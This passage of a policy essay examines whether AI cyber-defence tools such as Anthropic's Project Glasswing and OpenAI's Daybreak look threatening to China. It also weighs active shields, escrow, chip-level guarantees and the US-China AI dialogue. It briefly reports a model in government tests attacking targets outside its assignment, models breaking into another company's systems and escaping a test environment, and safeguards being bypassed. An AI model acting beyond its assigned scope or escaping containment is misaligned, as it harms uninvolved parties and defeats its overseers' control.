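The 11 outside launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

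On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. For most participants, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

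Anthropic's existing rules prohibit access from within China, Fortune (2026) reports, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused service to any Chinese-controlled firm, wherever it is based. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* adds that OpenAI had restricted Chinese developers' access the year before. In its April announcement, Anthropic also named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and said that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

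The U.S. government then went further than Anthropic wanted. On June 12 it barred all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find. Two weeks later the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

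Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of the three levels of access described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Applicants must prove their identity, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analyzing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
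| Red Team | Authorized test attacks, and developing tools for them | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organizations, after a review with the U.S. government | Up to 25 |

OpenAI's program is called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access on August 10, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved defenders. OpenAI also committed $1 billion over six months to subsidize access for groups such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, because tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI began releasing Astra on September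 3, the general version refused advanced hacking requests, but OpenAI planned to loosen those safeguards for users approved through Daybreak.

### What the models can do

Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By May 22 Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic sells the model and these are its own figures, but the makers of OpenBSD and other affected software have repaired the flaws that Anthropic described in detail.

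The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has less stake in making the results look good. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found models improving at its hacking tasks faster than the earlier trend. In September it reported on simulated tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured what the model can do without its filters, which a foreign government would also want to know. The result is also bad for defenders, who need a tool that stays on the systems they assign to it.

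*CyberScoop* reports that on OpenAI's own test of complex hacking requests, the public model, Sol, succeeded 1.5 percent of the time and the restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, succeeded 95 percent of the time. *Axios* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as a more permissive version of Sol, so most of this gap probably comes from Sol's refusals rather than a difference in skill. A Chinese planner could therefore assume that an American company can quickly make a public model much more useful to hackers, and that the American government can ask the company to do so.

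### A search for flaws resembles preparation for an attack

A software flaw that an AI model finds for engineers to repair can also give attackers a way in. A hospital's security team and a foreign intelligence service would both start by using the model to find flaws. In Jervis's terms, outsiders can't distinguish defensive from offensive use until someone repairs or exploits a flaw.

Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity, described an older form of this problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). Breaking into a well-defended network takes time, so a government that wants to be able to disrupt a rival's systems in a crisis has to get in months or years beforehand. But a government that only wants to protect itself also has reason to break into foreign networks, because it can learn there which tools the rival's hackers have and whom they plan to attack. In one of Buchanan's examples,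 the National Security Agency broke into the systems of Chinese hackers and used what it learned to defend American networks.

A country that discovers such an intrusion cannot easily tell whether the intruder is gathering warnings or preparing an attack. An intruder who came to gather warnings can often use the same access to attack later. Buchanan argued that the country will tend to assume the worst and respond with intrusions of its own, which makes this a security dilemma.

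Project Glasswing mostly avoids this problem because its participants examine software they own or that anyone can download. They don't have to enter a Chinese network, so China has no intrusion to discover, and the program is less provocative than the operations Buchanan studied. But attackers can still use the flaws it finds, since a flaw in an operating system exists on every computer that runs it, including those in Chinese banks and ministries. A Chinese official would still have to guess what the Americans intended to do with the flaws they had found.

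AISI's result for Astra could bring the older problem back. A defender might ask a model to test his own company's network, and the model might then attack a supplier's computers in another country. The government there would see an American intrusion and would find it hard to verify the defender's claim that he hadn't intended it. OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems in July.

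### Published patches and withheld flaws

What the finder does next matters more than how he found the flaw. If he tells the software's maker, the maker can publish a patch that fixes the flaw for everyone who installs it, including the rival. If he tells nobody, he can use the flaw against the rival until someone else finds it.

Suppose the United States and China run the same software, which has 100 serious undiscovered flaws. An American model can find 60 of them, and a Chinese model can find 30 of those 60. The table shows how many known flaws each country could still use against the other after four American decisions.

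| What the Americans do | Ways into Chinese systems | Ways into American systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish patches for all 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish 50 and keep 10 | 10 | About 5 |
| Keep all 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Keep all 60, but quietly repair American systems | 60 | 0 |

Publishing everything leaves neither country with a way into the other's systems. It resembles Reagan's offer to share his missile shield, except that China doesn't have to trust a future president to deliver. Everyone gets a patch for open-source software at the same time, and Chinese engineers can check what it does. Publishing also closes routes that American intelligence agencies could have used.

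The option in the last row would alarm China most, but it is hard to carry out because thousands of companies would have to alter widely used software and keep the change secret. America also has a good selfish reason to publish flaws. Withholding them without that secret repair leaves American hospitals and power companies exposed, and as Chinese models improve, they will find more of the withheld flaws.

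A Chinese observer would have trouble telling the first row from the second, because he could count the 50 patches but not the ten flaws the Americans had kept. A single serious flaw might be enough to get into an important system. In April Anthropic tried to solve a small part of this problem. It published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for many unpatched flaws and promised to release the details once patches were available. Anyone can then check that the details match what Anthropic had in April. Such a match can show that the company disclosed a particular flaw, but not that it or the government kept no others.

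Even someone who plans to publish every flaw they find has a temporary stock they could exploit. Anthropic said in May that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. More than 10,000 were found within weeks, so many must have stayed unpatched for some time while a small number of mostly American organizations knew about them. Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw, which temporarily increases the risk to anyone slow to install it. Chinese companies without similar AI tools might well be slower to install patches.

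### What the tools protect

Most of the software in Glasswing runs civilian systems such as banking, medical records and power grids, so in Cold War terms the program is mainly passive city defense. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also operate data centers that train or run advanced AI, and Nvidia designs the chips. Improving these companies' security is also project protection, and it reduces the exposure to hacking that MAIM depends on. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced an attempt to separate the two kinds of protection.

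How much protection the tools provide will depend on how quickly operators patch the flaws. A flaw that a model finds in an afternoon may stay open for years in a water plant's control system because the operator cannot easily shut it down for an update. Patches also won't stop intruders who use stolen passwords. But even partial patching could matter to a rival that had spent years getting into American networks. China, for example, might lose some of the access it would want in a crisis without knowing in advance which parts. That could tempt it to use the access early, although losing a few routes at a time is a much weaker reason to attack than being about to lose a whole deterrent.

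The defenders' lead may also be short. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Jie Tang, a professor who founded the Chinese AI company Z.ai, similarly expected a Chinese equivalent before the first quarter of 2027, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. Anthropic still hopes to give defenders a "permanent advantage". A rival that took this hope seriously, and thought it applied only to American defenders, would have more to fear than one that expected to catch up by the spring.

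### What Chinese officials and companies said

In the first known Chinese reaction, a representative of a Chinese research institute urged Anthropic to give Beijing access to Mythos at a meeting in Singapore in April, and the company refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that this was not an official demand, though such conversations often prepare the way for diplomacy. White House officials were alarmed, and some saw it as another sign that Beijing would try every route to acquire the model. Like the Chinese officials who later complained, they quickly suspected that the other side wanted the tool for an attack.

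On June 24, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, responded by presenting two AI tools, one that finds flaws and one that automates defense. He warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems while China had nothing similar. *The Decoder* reports that he compared Mythos's abilities to nuclear weapons and called for an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability". He took the American order of June 12 as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly.

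Zhou's worry is most justified for software that only China uses. Glasswing's participants have little reason to look for flaws in it, and an American agency that found some would have little reason to report them. As China replaces more foreign software with its own, it will benefit less from American patches.

Zhou's speech also advertised 360, which sells cybersecurity products and benefits when customers fear an American model. The company claimed that its tool had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters could not verify these claims, according to The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Zhou sits on China's top political advisory body, but that does not make him a government spokesman.

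In August, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes. This is more useful than a speech because it concerns private views, although the sources were anonymous and may have wanted to influence the summit planned for September. The Business Times carried the report as *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, in which Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, links this concern to a broader fear that American AI companies could pass customers' data to the government or the military.

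On August 30 Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, set conditions for AI talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Washington would have to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and both sides would have to agree where "genuine security threats" end and competition begins. The demand for audits could bear directly on withheld flaws, though the post did not mention them.

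Official Chinese statements were sharper in September, but the occasion was an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for continued limits on chip sales to China. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. The Commerce Ministry meanwhile rejected an American charge that Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from American models. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also reports that a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back innovation elsewhere. These statements show how bad relations had become, but they are poor evidence about giving tools to defenders.

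In these complaints, Chinese speakers objected to the model's ability to attack and to being denied access to it, not to Americans repairing their own software. They did not say publicly that they feared safer American infrastructure would make Washington bolder, as critics once feared fallout shelters would.

### What China changed

China's known actions were much milder than its language. The August report said that Beijing was preparing no immediate action against Anthropic or other American developers. Officials were drafting responses, including sanctions and a place on a restricted-entity list, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. Neither would have hurt Anthropic much at first, since it does not operate in China. Beijing did impose export controls on two American rare-earth companies in June, but that came after the Pentagon decided to list major Chinese firms as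 supporters of the Chinese military.

The most relevant policy discussion concerned Chinese models. In July, ChinaTechNews.com's *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the country's most advanced models. Yuyuantantian later proposed releasing future models in tiers by power and risk, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI were doing. Neither step created a rule. If China adopted one, it would be copying the American policy rather than retaliating against it, and foreign users of China's freely available models could lose the most.

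Other causes could explain much of this. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and China was trying to catch up in AI long before Mythos. 360 probably built its tool partly from flaw databases and expertise it already had, since Zhou described it as a combination of models, existing knowledge and automated tools. Chinese officials also had their own reasons to worry about powerful Chinese models reaching people who would misuse them. Mythos probably made this work more urgent, and it gave advocates of Chinese tools a good argument for funding, as SDI did for the Soviet defense industry.

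The American order of June 12 may have damaged China's view of the program more than Glasswing itself did. Anthropic had presented its model as a way to protect software used worldwide. The government then treated the newer models as strategic goods that even friendly foreigners could not use, and twelve days later Zhou cited the order in his speech. Some restriction was probably necessary, because releasing such a model to everyone would have helped criminals before defenders could patch. But that argument justifies a head start for people who repair shared software, wherever they work, and does not require a "decisive lead" for one group of countries.

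## Proposals for defenses that cannot serve an attack

In most of the cases so far, the owner of a defense could only promise not to use it to support an attack. A few writers have looked for defenses that an aggressor could not use this way.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed the most direct version in the 1980s. In the past, he wrote, "defense has required weapons that are also useful for offense". He thought machines that could sense their surroundings might change this, because a designer could make a weapon that acted only against aggression. He called such automated defenses "active shields". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he compared them to the immune system, since tiny machines would hunt down dangerous self-copying machines much as white blood cells attack bacteria. Patell and Guest apply the idea to weapons that advanced AI might help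 to design.

### A shield that knows who started the war

An ordinary missile interceptor comes close to Drexler's description, since it can hardly destroy anything on the ground. But Andropov objected that a country could strike first with other weapons and then use its shield against the retaliation. To prevent this, the shield would have to switch itself off if its owner had struck first, because a lock that only kept interceptors from firing without provocation would still let them stop the retaliation.

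In the earlier example of city shields that stop 90 warheads, the attacker suffered only 10 hits. If the attacker's shield shut down after its first strike, it would suffer 100 hits, while the victim, whose shield still worked, would suffer 910. The ratio of the attacker's hits to the victim's would be 0.11, about the same as with no defenses and ten times better than with ordinary shields.

Patell and Guest describe a more general mechanism of this kind, "automatic degradation", which would lock or destroy some of a country's important assets, such as the power supply of its military data centers, once sensors detected that the country had struck first. They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious violations would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

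They argue that an active shield can reassure a rival only if the rival is confident that the weapon has the constraint, and that its owner can neither remove the constraint nor secretly build replacements without it. Active shields must also make up a large share of the owner's arsenal, because otherwise the owner could attack with its other weapons. Finally, the shield must be hard for either side to deceive about whether an attack has taken place.

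Deception may be the hardest problem. An owner could feed the shield false evidence of an enemy attack so that it would support the owner's own attack, and an enemy could hide a real attack from it. If the shield shut down after its owner's first strike, an enemy would want to fake such a strike just before launching its own. Each government would also have reason to propose tests that it secretly knew how to fool.

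A weapon can detect its own location more easily than it can determine who started a war, so Patell and Guest suggest that governments might agree more readily on limits based on location. Their example is a Minuteman III missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. But such a missile could not retaliate against that rival either, so the limit would remove the deterrent along with the threat. Such limits make more sense for weapons that a country does not need for retaliation.

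Drexler suggested to Patell and Guest that a shield could be useful without a perfect guarantee. A rival would have less to fear if a defensive use would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail. This is a sensible standard, although a nuclear power would want both outcomes to be almost certain.

### Why a one-time sacrifice proves little

Active shields are one of several ways the United States could reassure its rivals, a strategy Patell and Guest call restraint. They present restraint as a way to protect Americans, because a rival that feared for its survival might attack before the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage.

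They identify two main obstacles. The "power shift problem" is that a promise a state makes before gaining a decisive advantage may not bind it afterwards. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish it for breaking its word. The "type shift problem" is that a state's intentions can change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination looks easy.

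A government might try to prove its good intentions by making a large sacrifice, such as scrapping some of its weapons. Patell and Guest use a formal model to show why a one-time sacrifice would not work. Suppose a rival will attack unless the United States looks restrained, and the United States would lose 20 in the resulting war. An aggressive American government would also gain 100 from dominating the rival later.

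| American government | Most it would pay to look restrained | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrained | 20 | It avoids the war |
| Aggressive | 120 | It avoids the war and can still dominate the rival later |

An aggressive government would make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, and larger ones too. The rival therefore learns nothing from the sacrifice about which kind of government it faces.

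A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is more useful. If domination would bring a gain of 100 and a penalty of 110, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word. The rival still cannot tell whether the government is aggressive, but that matters less. Finding a large enough penalty is difficult. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. And if AI raised the gain from domination to 1,000, a penalty of 110 would no longer deter an aggressive government.

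### Holding assets in escrow

The United States could instead deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. It would recover the deposit by holding back, whereas in Quek's example of shelters, a state recovers part of the shelters' cost by fighting.

Patell and Guest see three difficulties. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack. The right amount is also hard to set, because a sum large enough to restrain a future superpower would be politically impossible today. And a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might take the assets back by force.

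Their most practical suggestion is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. American companies could use them remotely for as long as the arrangement lasted, so nobody would need to set a return date. American policy is moving the other way. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad.

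Patell and Guest also consider more ordinary measures, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording would matter because an AI-run attack could fall outside the rule. A 2014 bill, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-run attack might meet neither condition. A rival could also take new rules on AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were coming.

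### Taking away the ability to attack

A "foreclosure guarantee" would make domination impossible, or nearly so, rather than just difficult. American AI systems could either lack the necessary abilities, such as designing entirely new kinds of weapons, or have them but refuse to use them, no matter who gave the order.

Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's files can cheaply train it to stop refusing. An AI system that would never design a weapon might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into one, or help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider making each generation pass the restriction on to the next, but warn that this could itself be dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct an AI system's goals, and someone could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

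The rival would also have to verify that every advanced American AI system it knew about had the restriction, and that there were no hidden ones. Checking the known systems could expose trade secrets, and ruling out hidden ones might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

### Checks built into AI chips

Hardware could help with this verification. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips. It would produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done and could commit the chip to certain rules in future. A country might then be able to show that a data center had kept to an agreement without handing over the models inside.

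Each country would have to trust hardware that the other might have tampered with. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, the kind of tampering a Chinese engineer would worry about. The two sides could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could supply its own processor for the same device, which would lock down if the processors gave different results.

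They would also need to oversee production. Aarne and Petrie want international inspectors in the factories, tamper-resistant enclosures around the chips, and a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. Inspectors would thoroughly test a small random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. But a spy might need only one compromised device to smuggle out a powerful model. This test would have only a one in 1,000 chance of catching that device, so other layers of inspection would be needed to find it.

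No country has such a system. Aarne and Petrie think governments could expand a basic version fairly quickly, but Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might need "several years" of development. Governments would also have to track powerful chips made without the processor. Even then, the chips could show only what computations a country had run, not what it would do with the resulting discoveries.

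### Rivals who are unsure

Patell and Guest think the available measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it in a way that threatens its survival. They are more hopeful about a rival that doubts whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States will get it or would use it that way.

Suppose the rival would lose 20 units from a preventive war and 100 from being dominated. It has reason to attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20 percent.

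| | Before assurances | After modest assurances | After a sudden American advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A decisive advantage is possible | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| If so, the United States gets one | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| If so, it dominates the rival | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of being dominated | 25% | 19% | 41% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how assurances that would never satisfy a frightened rival could still stop an uncertain one from attacking. And if a rival expects to catch up, the assurances only have to last until it does.

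This is the most persuasive part of the case for restraint, since real governments are uncertain about all three questions. But as the last column shows, modest assurances work only while a decisive advantage seems doubtful, and a visible breakthrough could cancel their effect within weeks. They are therefore most useful for gaining time for stronger measures.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

The United States and China now have an official place to exchange such assurances. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Five days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks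 and benefits. China confirmed both the next day but called the second the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

On November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging these methods could become a step toward verification, because governments must agree on tests for a dangerous ability before they can check that a model lacks it. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for joint work on global rules and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

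Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, and Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was vaguer than Bessent's, mentioning human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article adds that Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

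Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both governments followed the rule strictly, it would reassure a rival only about wars that machines might start by themselves, since a human could still order a first strike.

The incident channel addresses a more immediate danger, such as an American model breaking into a Chinese company's computers by accident. Washington could quickly tell Beijing and support its account by sharing technical records and helping to repair the damage. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government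 appears to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue in November.

Patell and Guest consider private assurances "cheap talk" on their own, because a government gives up nothing by making them. But regular meetings let the two sides renew their assurances as leaders and intentions change, and negotiate commitments that would require them to give something up. So far the two governments have announced no such commitment.

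The United States has meanwhile tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write the new rule. In the interview in which he described the military understanding, Bessent also called the American lead in AI the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That may be good policy, but it would have done little to reassure a Chinese official looking for signs of restraint. Trump and Xi may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

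## Where the comparison between nuclear defenses and AI resilience breaks down

Drexler's active shields would need special engineering to keep a rival safe from them. Hospital backups, disease surveillance and spare transformers are a form of city defense, but they may not need such engineering. Most of their differences from missile shields and fallout shelters make them less threatening, though a few make them more threatening.

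### Nuclear retaliation survives

In the earlier nuclear example, a city shield cut the hits on an attacker from 100 to 10. A hospital that can work without its computers does not stop warheads, so a rival with a secure second-strike force can still destroy the country's cities.

Suppose a country is considering attacking a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could retaliate with AI, for example by shutting down power grids and banks, and with nuclear weapons. Say the AI retaliation could do 40 units of harm and the nuclear retaliation 1,000. If the country became resilient enough to prevent three-quarters of the AI harm, the total possible harm would fall from 1,040 to 1,010, or about 3 percent, which would give it little more reason to attack.

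But the rival might not use its nuclear weapons. If the country attacked only with AI, it might not believe the rival's threat of a nuclear reply, because that reply would invite nuclear retaliation. Only the AI reply would then deter the country, and the backups would cut the deterrent from 40 to 10, a 75 percent reduction, compared with 3 percent when the nuclear reply also counts. In practice, the country would probably think a nuclear reply unlikely but possible.

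| Chance of a nuclear reply | Expected harm before resilience | Expected harm after | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40 | 10 | 75% |
| 1% | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| 10% | 140 | 110 | 21% |
| 100% | 1,040 | 1,010 | 3% |

Whether resilience undermines deterrence therefore depends on which threatened response deters an attack, and that depends on what is at stake. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a nuclear threat is believable only when the country making it faces a nearly existential threat. The United States could not credibly threaten Russia with nuclear war over Ukraine, and they doubt that it could credibly threaten China over expansion in the South China Sea. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* adds cases in which nuclear weapons failed to prevent direct attacks on the countries that had them. Ukraine has struck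 targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces, Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities, and India and Pakistan struck deep inside each other's territory in May 2025. However, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack, so nuclear retaliation cannot be ruled out.

So a nuclear-armed rival that fears conquest loses almost nothing when its opponent becomes resilient. It could still lose much of its leverage in smaller disputes, such as those over trade or a reef, where nobody expects nuclear weapons to play a part. That is a real complaint, but a much smaller one than Soviet planners had about missile shields, and a poor reason to start a preventive war. A rival with no nuclear weapons is always in the top row of the table and has more to complain about.

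Food stocks, household generators and extra hospital beds would also save some people after a nuclear attack, so the two kinds of harm are not as separate as the example assumes. If these measures reduced the nuclear harm by 5 percent, they would remove 50 units, more than the 30 that resilience removed from the AI harm. The country would still face 960 units of harm, but a suspicious planner would have more reason to watch the food stocks than the software.

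### Attackers who cannot be deterred

In 1961 only the Soviet Union was likely to launch the kind of attack that American fallout shelters were meant to protect against. AI resilience also protects a country from criminals, terrorists and AI systems that malfunction, so a government with no hostile plans has good reason to pay for it. A rival that sees a government building it therefore learns little about that government's intentions. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a foreign government is planning aggression. If 90 percent of aggressive governments and 80 percent of peaceful ones would build backups for their hospitals, seeing the backups should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 11 percent.

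Mutual vulnerability also offers no protection against most of these attackers. Glaser could argue that mutual exposure to missiles kept two governments cautious, but that argument does not extend to a criminal gang. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists several ways AI could make deterrence fail. A government might be unable to trace a sophisticated cyberattack, or a pathogen that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill. An AI system outside human control might not respond to threats at all.

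One response that Generous and colleagues consider, distributing rapid countermeasures to chemical and biological weapons around the country, resembles civil defense. They admit that it might not work well and that governments dislike paying in advance for threats that may never materialize. They also wrote, in November 2025, that AI did not yet seem to let small groups threaten a nation's survival. Two of them work at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the third is a guest scientist there. They call for a larger role for such laboratories, so they have some interest in stressing the danger. But in July 2026, models broke out of OpenAI's test environment, which showed that at least the malfunctions are real.

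When an attack is hard to trace, resilience can also calm a crisis. If the power fails across several states, officials may not know for days whether a foreign government, a gang or a runaway program caused it. Like Jervis's states that are hard to destroy, a country that restores power within hours can wait to find out who was responsible before it retaliates.

However, a defense built against one threat can also work against others. A backup that restores a hospital's records after a ransom demand works just as well after a Chinese attack, and a government planning aggression could truthfully say that it was worried about criminals. Similarly, the Johnson administration justified Sentinel by the threat from China, but its interceptors could also have been fired at Soviet missiles. Other governments therefore can't infer much from a country's resilience about whether its intentions are hostile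 or peaceful.

### Harm that comes in small units

If 1,000 cyberattacks would each close one hospital for a day, defenses that stop 300 of them keep 300 hospitals open. If an enemy fires 1,000 nuclear warheads at a country's cities, defenses that stop 300 leave 700, which is enough to destroy every large city several times over. Partial protection helps far more against the cyberattacks because each one does limited damage to a separate target.

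This makes resilience easier to justify, since a government can start with cheap, imperfect measures and benefit from each. It also removes the point at which a country suddenly becomes safe enough to attack others, and with it a rival's reason to strike before that point. But the rival starts losing leverage immediately. The interceptors around Moscow barely reduced the United States' ability to retaliate, whereas even a modest improvement in American power companies' security might close some of the routes that Chinese hackers use.

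With some AI-enabled threats, a single failure can cause widespread harm. An engineered pathogen that escapes detection once can spread to everyone, so catching nine outbreaks out of ten may not help much. Thousands of hospitals may run the same software and fail together, as many companies did in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. A defense against these threats, like a defense against nuclear weapons, has to be very good to be worth much. But a pandemic would probably reach the country that started it, which makes it a bad way to retaliate. A government that does not rely on pathogens to retaliate loses none of that ability when its rival gets better at stopping outbreaks.

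### No agreed vulnerability to upset

The ABM Treaty committed both superpowers to leaving most of their territory undefended against missiles. No government has made a similar promise about AI-enabled attacks, so a country that makes its society more resilient breaks no agreement. MAIM's supporters propose mutual vulnerability for AI projects but not for hospitals, and China could hardly ask the United States in public to leave its hospitals vulnerable to hacking.

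Nobody knows how vulnerable each society is to AI, either. Nuclear planners could count missiles, estimate what each would destroy, and detect new nuclear powers. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute recalls that American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, and that some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect superintelligence. The 40 units of AI harm in the example could as easily be 4 or 400, and the two governments might disagree about the number.

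The uncertainty may help at first, because a rival that never knew how much leverage it had will not notice losing a little of it. It helps less once the rival becomes suspicious. Under the ABM Treaty, a government accused of building a national shield could point to the limit of 100 interceptors and invite the other side to count them, but a government accused of making itself too resilient would have no such limit to cite. A rival can also rely on a vulnerability that nobody agreed to preserve. If China has spent years getting into American networks, the lack of a treaty protecting its access will not make losing that access less worrying.

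### Slow, scattered and hard to limit by treaty

Resilience consists of many small decisions by hospitals, power companies, software makers and local governments, most of which take years to carry out. A rival has time to see the change coming and become more resilient too. But a government could order banks and power plants to disconnect from the internet within hours. If it did so during a confrontation, a rival might suspect an imminent attack, just as it might if the government evacuated a city.

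Resilience work is also nearly impossible to limit by treaty because it is slow and scattered. Satellites could check the ABM Treaty's limits on radars, but inspectors would have to examine offline records, staff training and manual procedures in thousands of organizations. Published software patches protect both sides anyway. A rival that did feel threatened could not get a reliable promise that the other side would stop at a certain level.

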